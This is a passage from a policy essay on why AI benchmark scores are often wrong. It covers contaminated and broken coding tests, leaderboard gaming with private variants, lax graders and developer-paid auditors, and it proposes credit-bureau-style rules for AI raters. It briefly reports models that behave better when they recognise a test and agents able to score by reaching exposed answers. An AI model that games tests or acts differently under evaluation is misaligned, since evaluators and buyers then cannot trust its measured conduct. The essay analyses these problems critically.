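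Those 82 problems are about 16 per cent of the benchmark, so a model that solved every sound problem and none of the flawed ones would score about 84 per cent. Because the best models had already reached 80.9 per cent, further progress would have been hard to see.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark from the data company Scale AI. It retracted the advice less than five months later, on 8 July 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* (2026). OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents supervised by a researcher counted 200 broken tasks, and human engineers counted 249. In one broken task, The Decoder reports, the instructions specified a single space but the hidden test required two.

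The best score on SWE-Bench Pro had climbed from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. If 200 tasks were broken and 531 were sound, the best model must have passed at least 56 broken tasks, because a score of 80.3 per cent means passing 587. One likely reason is that some of the tests were too lax. The engineers judged that the main flaw in 9.4 per cent of tasks was a test that would accept an incomplete solution, while the AI agents put the figure at 4.1 per cent. Nobody could tell from the headline score whether lax tests had raised it more than overly strict tests had lowered it.

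### Models that have seen the answers

Contamination also made scores on SWE-bench Verified too high. The benchmark's questions and answers are public, and developers train models on public text, so a model may have been trained on the solutions before it was tested.

OpenAI became suspicious when its GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. The hidden tests for one of them required a setting called "edit_only", which the problem description didn't specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the approximate software release that had introduced the setting. OpenAI then used another model to prompt GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every problem in the benchmark. All three could reproduce details of some problems or the original programmers' fixes. In one case, Gemini did this when given only the problem's identification number.

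The 31 problems alone are worth about six points. Contamination raises a score and overly strict tests lower it, so a contaminated model can end up with a plausible total because the two errors offset each other.

### The wrong model

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download, and advertised its second place on the LMArena leaderboard (now Arena). But the public had voted on an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation. When LMArena added the version people could download, it ranked about thirtieth. A credit bureau makes a similar mistake when it puts one person's payments in another person's file, although in this case Meta supplied the wrong record and benefited from it.

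LMArena changed its policies and said that Meta should have made the difference clearer. Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reported that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the leaderboard before releasing Llama 4. A developer could test many variants this way and publish only the best result.

Testing several variants and publishing only the best score produces a flattering result even if all the variants are equally good. Suppose a developer submits 27 identical models, and chance in the voting typically moves each score 10 points up or down. The best of the 27 will score about 20 points too high on average. LMArena disputed the paper's conclusions. New votes after a release should also gradually correct an inflated score, provided the developer releases the variant it tested, but Meta did not do this with Maverick.

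### Settings, graders and averages

The same model can get different scores on the same test. GDP.pdf tests how well models answer questions about long documents. Its maker, Surge AI, gives each model the original file. Artificial Analysis instead gives it the extracted text, with pictures of the pages if the model can read them, and uses a different AI model as the judge. Artificial Analysis warns readers not to compare the two sets of scores directly, but someone who sees only the test's name and a percentage won't know this.

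Chance can also distort ratings. To save time and money, Chandra and colleagues ran each system through their physics problems only once under each set of conditions. A Chinese model, GLM 5.3, solved 26 of the 50 problems without web search and 21 with it. The score fell because the model made a sign error early in a set of linked problems and carried it through the rest, not because internet access made it worse at physics.

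An AI grader makes errors of its own, and it can't catch errors in the answer key. The standard instructions for grading Humanity's Last Exam tell the grader not to solve the problem or "argue for any answer different than" the one in the key. This keeps grading consistent, but if the key is wrong, a grader that follows its instructions has to mark the correct answer wrong.

Tests can also give credit for work that was not done. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu et al., 2025) examined tests of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. τ-bench, a customer service test, counted empty responses as successes. SWE-Lancer, a freelance programming test, did not keep the answers out of the agents' reach, so an agent could score 100 per cent without solving any tasks.

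An accurate score can also become wrong within a month, because developers update a model or the product around it and keep the name. Some models behave better when they recognise a test, so an evaluator may overrate their conduct.

### Which errors flatter a system?

Most of these mistakes push a score in a predictable direction:

| Mistake | Usual effect on the score | Who has a reason to report it |
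| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong answer in the key | Too low | The developer |
| Strict test or short time limit | Too low | The developer |
| Lax test or grader | Too high | Rival developers |
| Contamination | Too high | Rival developers, if they are cleaner |
| Testing a better version than the one on sale | Too high | Rival developers |
| Publishing the best of many attempts | Too high | Rivals who made fewer attempts |
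| Good behaviour only during tests | Too high | Nobody with a commercial interest |
| Outdated score | Either | The developer, if the new version is better |

A score that is too low mainly hurts the developer, though patients may also lose a little if the hospital buys a worse product instead. The developer has good reason to check the answers the grader rejected, and often can. A score that is too high hurts the hospital and its patients, who can't easily notice the error because the hospital sees the 78 per cent and not the thousand answers.

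Researchers have also mostly looked for errors by starting with a model's failures. FutureHouse began checking the exam after testing its own agent on it. OpenAI's first audit covered only the problems its model kept failing, and Chandra and colleagues rechecked the answers Astra seemed to have got wrong. This is a sensible way to find wrong answer keys and saves a great deal of expensive expert time, but it will hardly ever find points that a model was wrongly given. The FTC's accuracy study found few errors in borrowers' favour for much the same reason.

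Competitors expose some of the errors that flatter an AI system. Several of Singh's co-authors worked at Cohere, whose models competed with Meta's on the leaderboard. A developer will sometimes report a flattering error of its own, as OpenAI did when it published evidence that GPT-5.2 had seen the answers. OpenAI deserves credit for that, although the admission did it less harm because its competitors' models had seen them too. Credit reports lack such rivals, because a lender gains nothing by finding out that another lender's customer has an undeservedly good score. Hospitals and patients still can't count on competitors to expose errors in AI ratings. Competitors will report contamination only if they have avoided it themselves, and they have little interest in a small product that takes no customers from them.

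In tests of whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, a low score makes the model look safe. If the answer key is wrong or the tests are too strict, the model will look less dangerous than it is, and the developer will benefit from the kind of mistake it would normally complain about. OpenAI uses coding scores partly to track its models' capabilities under its own safety policy. In its second audit, it acknowledged that flaws in evaluations can lead a company to misrepresent how safe a model is.

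### How people correct mistakes now

Most corrections begin with an informal complaint. Scale AI and the non-profit Center for AI Safety, which built Humanity's Last Exam, invited the public to report errors in it. Scale AI then offered payment for major errors that were hard to notice, but only to the first person to report each one. Paying strangers is a cheap way to get more checking, and it gives people with no stake in a model's score a reason to look. Still, FutureHouse later found many disputed answers in the exam.

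Complaints about a benchmark may go unanswered. A programmer who independently audited SWE-Bench Pro estimated that 15 to 24 per cent of its tasks were unsolvable, and said he had reported the problem to the project and got no reply. OpenAI's audit, by contrast, received wide attention.

Some evaluators also let the developer see a report before they publish it. This catches factual mistakes early, and evaluators who need access to unreleased models may have little choice but to agree. METR disclosed in its 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5 that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to review and approve the text. A developer in that position will point out anything that makes its model look worse than it is, but it has no reason to point out a lax grader that inflates the model's scores.

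Public corrections are easier to study. Artificial Analysis publishes a history of its index, which went through nine versions between January and November 2026. Many of the changes only swapped old tests for harder ones, but at least four versions fixed mistakes in questions or grading. In September, the firm raised the time limit for running a model's code on one test from 60 to 300 seconds because correct but slow code had been failing. In November, it regraded every model on a physics test after the test's authors improved the grading. The corrections usually seem small. An August update that included a fix to one test's grader raised scores slightly and left the rankings largely unchanged, according to Artificial Analysis (2026).

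Regrading reaches further than a credit bureau's dispute process, because it changes the score of every model the mistake affected, whether or not its developer complained.

Nobody seems to track how many complaints evaluators receive, how many they accept, or how long they take to respond. Judging by the dates that are public, response times vary a lot. OpenAI took less than five months to withdraw its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro. The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam had acknowledged the disagreement over their biology and chemistry answers by September 2025, but Artificial Analysis kept the exam in its index until October 2026, when it switched to HLE-Diamond. Meanwhile, many people must have looked up a model's rating without knowing about the problem. A hospital that chose its chatbot that way would have to read the version history to learn that Artificial Analysis had replaced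 the test.

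## Which credit bureau rules would suit raters of AI systems?

A borrower who gets a mistake deleted can make the credit bureau tell the lenders that recently saw it. No American law makes a rater of AI systems tell its readers that it has replaced a flawed test, so a hospital that chose its chatbot because of that test has no similar protection. Lawmakers could easily write a similar rule for AI raters, but it is hard to say whether it would help, because nobody has tried applying credit bureau law to them.

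The fifty-year record covers only credit bureaus, so applying it to AI raters is an argument by analogy. The analogy is weakest on who needs protecting. Most of the FCRA protects borrowers, who have less money and information than the bureau. An AI developer often has more of both than its rater, may be the rater's client, and would gladly use the rights the FCRA gives borrowers to remove bad results.

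*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed plan for rating AI developers. It proposes that outside experts check the leading developers' safety claims, using confidential records as well as the products themselves. The paper draws on financial auditing, aviation, food testing and similar fields instead of credit reporting, yet several of its proposed rules resemble the FCRA's. Some of its many authors work for METR and Apollo Research, which already test models for developers, so they have an interest in who pays auditors and who can sue them.

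### Reasonable procedures

The accuracy clause doesn't make every error unlawful, and raters need the same allowance for mistakes. A rater that had to pay for every wrong answer key would probably stop publishing, since even the physicists who wrote the problems for TheoPhysEval made mistakes in their own solutions.

Bureaus have done worst in court when one change would have prevented the same mistake for many people, as when they matched records by name alone. Raters can make similar changes. A rater can submit a blank answer to see whether the grader passes it, which would have exposed the flaw in the customer service test that counted empty responses as successes. It can have a second programmer solve a sample of the coding tasks to see whether the hidden tests reject working code. It can also check the answer key on a random sample of questions, including some that the system got right.

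The main objection is that nobody has settled what a careful rater does. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that no accepted set of criteria exists for auditing the leading AI systems. For *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 people who work on checking AI systems or on standards and training for the job. Some said standards can narrow an assessment as well as guide it.

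More published guidance exists than a year ago, and a court or regulator could measure a rater's procedures against it. The testing bodies of nine countries and the European Union have issued joint guidance, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). It covers tests that score each answer without a human judge, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), and it is meant for outside evaluators. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what an assessment should disclose, including the tools the system could use, the methods for drawing out its abilities and the checks on the results.

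The history of credit bureaus suggests adding some specific minimum requirements to the general duty. Under that duty, TransUnion was still matching by name alone in 2011, forty years after the Act took effect, but a precise rule about identifiers led to the removal of nearly all civil judgments from credit reports in 2017. Precise rules would probably change how AI raters behave too, because they leave less to argue about. But AI tests change much faster than court records do, so somebody would have to revise the requirements every year.

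### How hard did the auditor look?

Brundage and colleagues propose labeling each audit with the level of confidence it supports, on a scale of four "AI Assurance Levels". They also give cost figures, which they call loose estimates.

| Level | Typical length | Estimated cost | What the audit could still miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Gaps between the company's documents and its practice; any deliberate concealment |
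| 2, moderate | Months | $1 million or more | Problems in systems the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

At level 1 the auditor mostly takes the company's word. At level 2 it relies on evidence it has gathered itself, for example by repeating some of the company's tests. At level 3 it has access to everything, including the model's internal workings. A level 4 audit would have to convince someone who expected the company to cheat, such as a rival government checking a treaty. The authors thought in January that level 1 was already achievable and that levels 3 and 4 would not be ready before 2027.

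A label is useful only if readers act on it, and experience with credit reports is discouraging. Deborah Wilson's landlord turned her down despite a warning in capital letters. Financial auditing has the opposite problem, which accountants call the expectations gap: the public tends to think that a clean audit rules out fraud, while auditors promise only reasonable assurance. A hospital has more reason to read the label than a landlord with many applicants. Still, a developer may advertise a system as "independently audited" without stating the level, so the rule should require anyone who quotes the rating to quote the level too.

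The prices are also a problem. A start-up selling a medical chatbot could not easily pay $300,000 for the lowest level, so the makers of most small products will have to rely on cheaper tests like those that leaderboards run.

### Is the tested system the one on sale?

The analogy with credit bureaus is closest when a score is attached to the wrong model. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick received another version's score, much as a borrower's credit report can list a stranger's debt.

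A version number isn't enough to identify the system being rated. Brundage and colleagues point out that a system built on the same model behaves differently if its developer changes the filters, tools or hidden instructions around the model, or sends some users to another model. They also report that companies have swapped in weaker models when their servers were busy, without telling evaluators. Tools matter more now than they used to. Many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026).

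A sensible rule would require the rating to name the version, settings and date, the developer to sign a statement that customers get the same version and settings, and the rater to buy access later like any customer and repeat the test. The repeat test needs a fairly large number of tasks. A system that passes 60 per cent of tasks can easily score anywhere from 46 to 74 per cent on 50 randomly chosen ones, so a 50-task check could miss a version that was ten points worse. With 500 tasks, the range narrows to about 56 to 64 per cent.

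Developers will object that no rater could test every version of their products, because they update them constantly and each hospital sets up its own copy. The European Union handles a similar problem with consumer products by letting most manufacturers declare that a product meets the rules. Manufacturers must keep the technical file and accept legal responsibility, and authorities make spot checks. Declarations work badly without those checks. Brundage and colleagues recount that Boeing itself came to certify 96 per cent of the 737 MAX's parts, and that 39 per cent of the employees who did this work on the regulator's behalf reported undue pressure from managers. Two of the planes crashed, killing 346 people.

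Buyers should hold this right, since they get the wrong product. The law could let a hospital cancel its contract if the chatbot it received was materially different from the one the rater tested.

### Who gets to see the test?

When Sergio Ramirez asked TransUnion for his file, the copy left out the terrorist-list alert that had led a dealer to refuse to sell him a car. People can't dispute an entry they haven't seen, so a developer would also need to see the records behind its rating. The equivalent of a credit file would be the questions, its system's answers and the grader's marks.

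A developer that reads an evaluator's test can contaminate it by training on it, whereas a borrower can read her credit file without changing her payment history. Developers often refuse to promise not to train on an evaluator's data, according to Brundage and colleagues.

A rater could disclose a test in portions. With a test of 1,000 questions, it could show the developer the marks on a random 200, retire those questions and write 200 new ones. If 10 per cent of the questions were flawed, the developer would see about 20 bad ones, enough to show that the rest needed checking. For tests that are too expensive to replace, an outside expert could read the full record in a secure room and report only on disputed items, as already happens with confidential papers during mergers. Raters can also plant marked phrases in a test and check later whether a new model has learned them. The National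 Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, has started a programme that tests models on data they have not seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance on Blind Test*.

The public needs a different kind of access. The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends disclosing as much as possible by default, so that others can judge an evaluation and, where feasible, repeat it. It makes an exception for material such as biological weapons questions and ways around a model's safeguards. UK AISI summarises this exception as "selective disclosure". A rater that holds back its questions can still publish its methods, settings and error checks.

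### Disputes that only raise the score

Bureaus usually settle a dispute by asking the lender that supplied the entry, which is why critics accuse them of parroting lenders. A rater would make the same mistake if it asked the person who wrote the disputed question. It should send the dispute to a specialist who had no part in writing or grading the test, and publish the result within a deadline such as the FCRA's 30 days.

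Brundage and colleagues propose something similar. The audited company could correct factual errors in a draft, the auditor would record the company's objections and its own answers, and an arbitrator could settle any remaining disputes. However, only the company could use this procedure. Likewise, only the subject of a credit report can dispute it, and in the FTC's accuracy study, far more scores rose than fell after disputes because people mostly disputed the entries that hurt them.

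Suppose a chatbot passes 300 of 500 tasks, and 10 per cent of the tasks are flawed. The flaws are spread evenly, so 30 are among its passes and 20 among its failures. The developer pays staff to check the failures, and they find all 20 flawed tasks. The rater agrees and drops them.

| | Passed | Tasks counted | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First published score | 300 | 500 | 60% |
| Rater drops the 20 flawed failures | 300 | 480 | 62.5% |
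| Rater drops all 50 flawed tasks | 270 | 450 | 60% |

All of the developer's complaints were correct, but acting on them made the score less accurate. If the rater had counted the 20 tasks as passes instead of dropping them, the score would have risen to 64 per cent. A rival that also scored 60 per cent but had no staff to spare for filing complaints would now rank lower on the leaderboard.

This result depends on whether the system passed or failed the flawed tasks. If all 50 were coding tasks whose tests rejected working code, it would have failed all of them. Dropping them would raise the score to 300 out of 450, or about 67 per cent, and that would be the better figure. OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro found both overly strict and overly lax tests, so a rater can't know which case applies until somebody checks the passes.

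Outsiders, including buyers, researchers and rival developers, therefore need the right to dispute a rating too. Because they will rarely be able to see the passes, the rater should also have to check a random sample of the tasks the system passed whenever a developer's disputes succeed. In the example, checking 100 of the 300 passes would find about ten flawed ones, which suggests about 30 overall, so there would be no reason to raise the score.

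This argument rests entirely on arithmetic and analogy. No one has studied how disputes have changed AI ratings, because raters don't publish the necessary figures.

A developer could also abuse the process by disputing everything, as some credit-repair firms do. Copying the FCRA's rule that a bureau must delete what it can't verify would make this worse. Under the U.S. Code, a bureau that deletes a disputed item within three business days doesn't have to send the dispute to the lender first, though it must still tell the lender about the deletion. That may be tolerable when it gives a borrower quick relief, but a developer could use the deletion rule to remove every task whose answer was hard to prove. Raters should be able to charge companies for disputes that fail. Such a fee would be unfair to borrowers but not to a firm worth billions.

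Sometimes no record can settle the dispute, as when specialists disagree about a biology question. The rater could then keep the question and publish a range. If the 50 doubtful tasks in the example stay doubtful, the chatbot's score is between 54 per cent (270 of 500) and 64 per cent (320 of 500). Buyers would find a range less convenient than a single number, but publishing one is more honest.

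### Telling the people who relied on it

Raters of AI systems would have to send out corrections automatically. A borrower has good reason to ask a credit bureau to send out a correction, because it helps her, but a developer whose score should fall from 78 to 70 won't ask.

The right to be told when a rating is corrected should belong to buyers of AI systems. A corrected credit report often comes too late to help a borrower who was refused a loan, but a hospital may use the same chatbot for years, so it can still switch products or tell its doctors to double-check doses.

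A rater has no list of the people who read its public leaderboard, but it knows its subscribers and could send them corrections. Developers know their customers, so a developer that used a score in its sales material could be required to pass on any correction. To avoid sending buyers trivial notices, the duty could apply only when a score changes by more than its margin of error. The FRONTIER Act would similarly require licensed verifiers to update their findings.

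### When a rating should lapse

The U.S. Code's *Requirements relating to information contained in consumer reports* removes a bankruptcy from credit reports ten years after the court's order. The rule is easy to follow and enforce because nobody has to judge whether the information still matters. It also gives people a second chance, which AI systems don't need, but AI ratings should still expire because they go out of date.

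A fixed term of years would be far too long for a rating of an AI system. Brundage and colleagues think that an audit's findings can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each certificate to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and to lapse or drop to a lower level when one of them changes materially. They admit that nobody agrees on how large a change must be to count as material. Automated tools that detect changes in a model's outputs could help, and a rater could also set an expiry date of, say, six months in case the tools miss a change.

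If every rating expired when the system changed, a developer could escape a bad one by releasing a trivial update. A good rating should therefore expire when the system changes, but a bad one should stay on display, with its date, until the rater has tested the new version. Credit law does the reverse, putting time limits on bad marks but not good ones. The difference makes sense because an outdated good rating can hurt patients, while an outdated bad one mostly hurts a company that can pay for a retest.

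### Measuring the raters

Good studies of credit report accuracy came only after Congress ordered a national one, and nobody seems to have repeated it since. That is strong evidence that private evaluators won't reliably measure their own accuracy. It doesn't show that measuring makes them more accurate, because nobody knows whether credit reports have improved.

A study of AI raters would be much easier to run because it would need only the raters' records, whereas the FTC had to persuade borrowers to take part, and few did. If an independent team checked 100 randomly chosen graded answers from each of 20 raters every year, at half an hour per answer, the work would take 1,000 hours, or roughly half a year for one person, although the team would need specialists in many subjects. It should sample passes as well as failures and publish the error rate per answer and per rating, because the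 debate about credit reports has for years confused error rates per item, per report and per person.

Brundage and colleagues suggest funding regular public reports on the quality of audits, including how often two auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. They also suggest having a second auditor repeat a finished audit with the same access, which would catch mistakes that checking the paperwork would miss.

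A rater that keeps its tests secret may refuse to hand over its records. A government can't easily force the operator of a private leaderboard to cooperate, but it can make cooperation a condition of official status. California could set this condition for the verification organisations it plans to designate.

### When the developer pays

The history of credit bureaus offers little guidance on raters paid by the companies they rate. Lenders, not borrowers, pay for credit reports, so a bureau has no reason to flatter borrowers. Evidence from other industries is not encouraging. Bond-rating agencies gave top grades to bad mortgage securities while the issuers were paying them. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting.

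Groves and colleagues call an assessor a "second party" if it has a contract with the company it assesses, and a "third party" only if it has none. Many of the firms that sell "third-party" AI audits would not qualify as third parties under this definition.

Auditors in other fields treat a client as a threat to their independence if it provides more than about 10 or 15 per cent of their fees. Brundage and colleagues doubt that AI auditors could stay under that limit, because there are so few leading developers. They say that from level 3 upwards somebody other than the audited company must pay, and they discuss insurers, industry levies and funds run by regulators. They lack the evidence to choose between these, but wanted progress on an alternative to payment by the audited company by the end of 2026.

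Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that AI developers pay into a common fund, which their industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, would start. A single developer could then no longer punish a harsh rater by hiring another. But developers could still punish a harsh rater together if they controlled the fund's board, so outsiders would have to run it.

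### Inspectors or lawsuits?

Inspectors and lawyers have both put pressure on credit bureaus. Lawsuits would do much more damage to AI raters than to credit bureaus, because most raters couldn't afford a settlement like Equifax's $100 million one.

AVERI, the non-profit that Miles Brundage founded, had raised $7.5 million by January towards a goal of $13 million, enough for 14 staff and two years of work, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). AVERI is a think tank and doesn't carry out audits, but its budget gives an idea of how much money non-profits in this field have. If 100,000 patients used a chatbot with a reckless rating, and the law entitled each of them to the FCRA's minimum of $100 for a wilful violation, the rater would owe $10 million, more than AVERI had raised.

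A suit by one plaintiff can also be expensive. A jury awarded Terry Cousin $50,000 for his losses and $4.47 million in punitive damages against Trans Union. The Fifth Circuit overturned the verdict in *Terry Cousin versus Trans Union Corporation*, where Judge DeMoss (2001) wrote that no reasonable jury could have found wilfulness or malice. The punitive award alone equals about eight months of AVERI's planned budget, and a small rater might have closed before winning its appeal. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors who face such risks to turn down the most dangerous systems, where outside checks matter most.

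So regulation of AI raters should rely mainly on supervision. Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the Enron scandal to inspect accounting firms. This body would set standards, accredit auditors, inspect their work and expel bad ones. The model is imperfect, since the board's inspectors keep finding auditors who complete checklists but miss larger problems.

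Governments could also do some of the testing themselves. *Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, compares nine audit regimes, mostly American, from aviation to company accounts. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where risks were severe or uncertain and auditors needed sensitive information. Letting a company choose its own auditor suited only well-understood risks with standard tests, conditions that advanced AI doesn't meet. The paper recommends that government staff run the tests that need access to a model's inner workings, and that supervised private raters test its outputs. A jurisdiction the size of the United States would need hundreds of staff for this. The study describes who does the auditing in each field but doesn't measure whether the audits work, so it is limited evidence of what governments should choose.

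The best argument against relying on a supervisor is the CFPB's retreat since February 2025. Brundage and colleagues would protect the supervisor they propose by giving it several sources of funding and letting several governments appoint its board. This might work but is untested. It would be safer to keep lawsuits as a backup and let people injured by a negligent rater recover their actual losses, up to the limit of the insurance the rater would have to carry. They should not be able to claim fixed sums per person, which make class actions so powerful against bureaus.

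### Protecting honest raters

The U.S. Code (2024) gives bureaus limited protection from lawsuits in return for opening their files, and raters could have a similar bargain. If a rater followed published procedures, kept its records and answered disputes on time, a developer could not sue it over a bad rating unless the rater knew the rating was false or seriously doubted it.

Published ratings already have much of this protection under the First Amendment, so the bargain would most benefit raters that sell confidential reports. It would also help small raters get lawsuits dismissed early. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "safe harbor" to stop developers from suspending the accounts of researchers who test their products in good faith.

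Protection for honest raters could also cover careless ones who were too generous. The FCRA could not avoid this problem entirely, because the person harmed by a false credit report is usually the same person whose lawsuit the bureau fears. With AI ratings they are different people, since a harsh rating hurts the developer and a generous one hurts the patient. The law can therefore block the developer's claim and still allow the patient's. The FRONTIER Act would block the wrong claims, protecting verifiers from most claims by the victims of a catastrophe.
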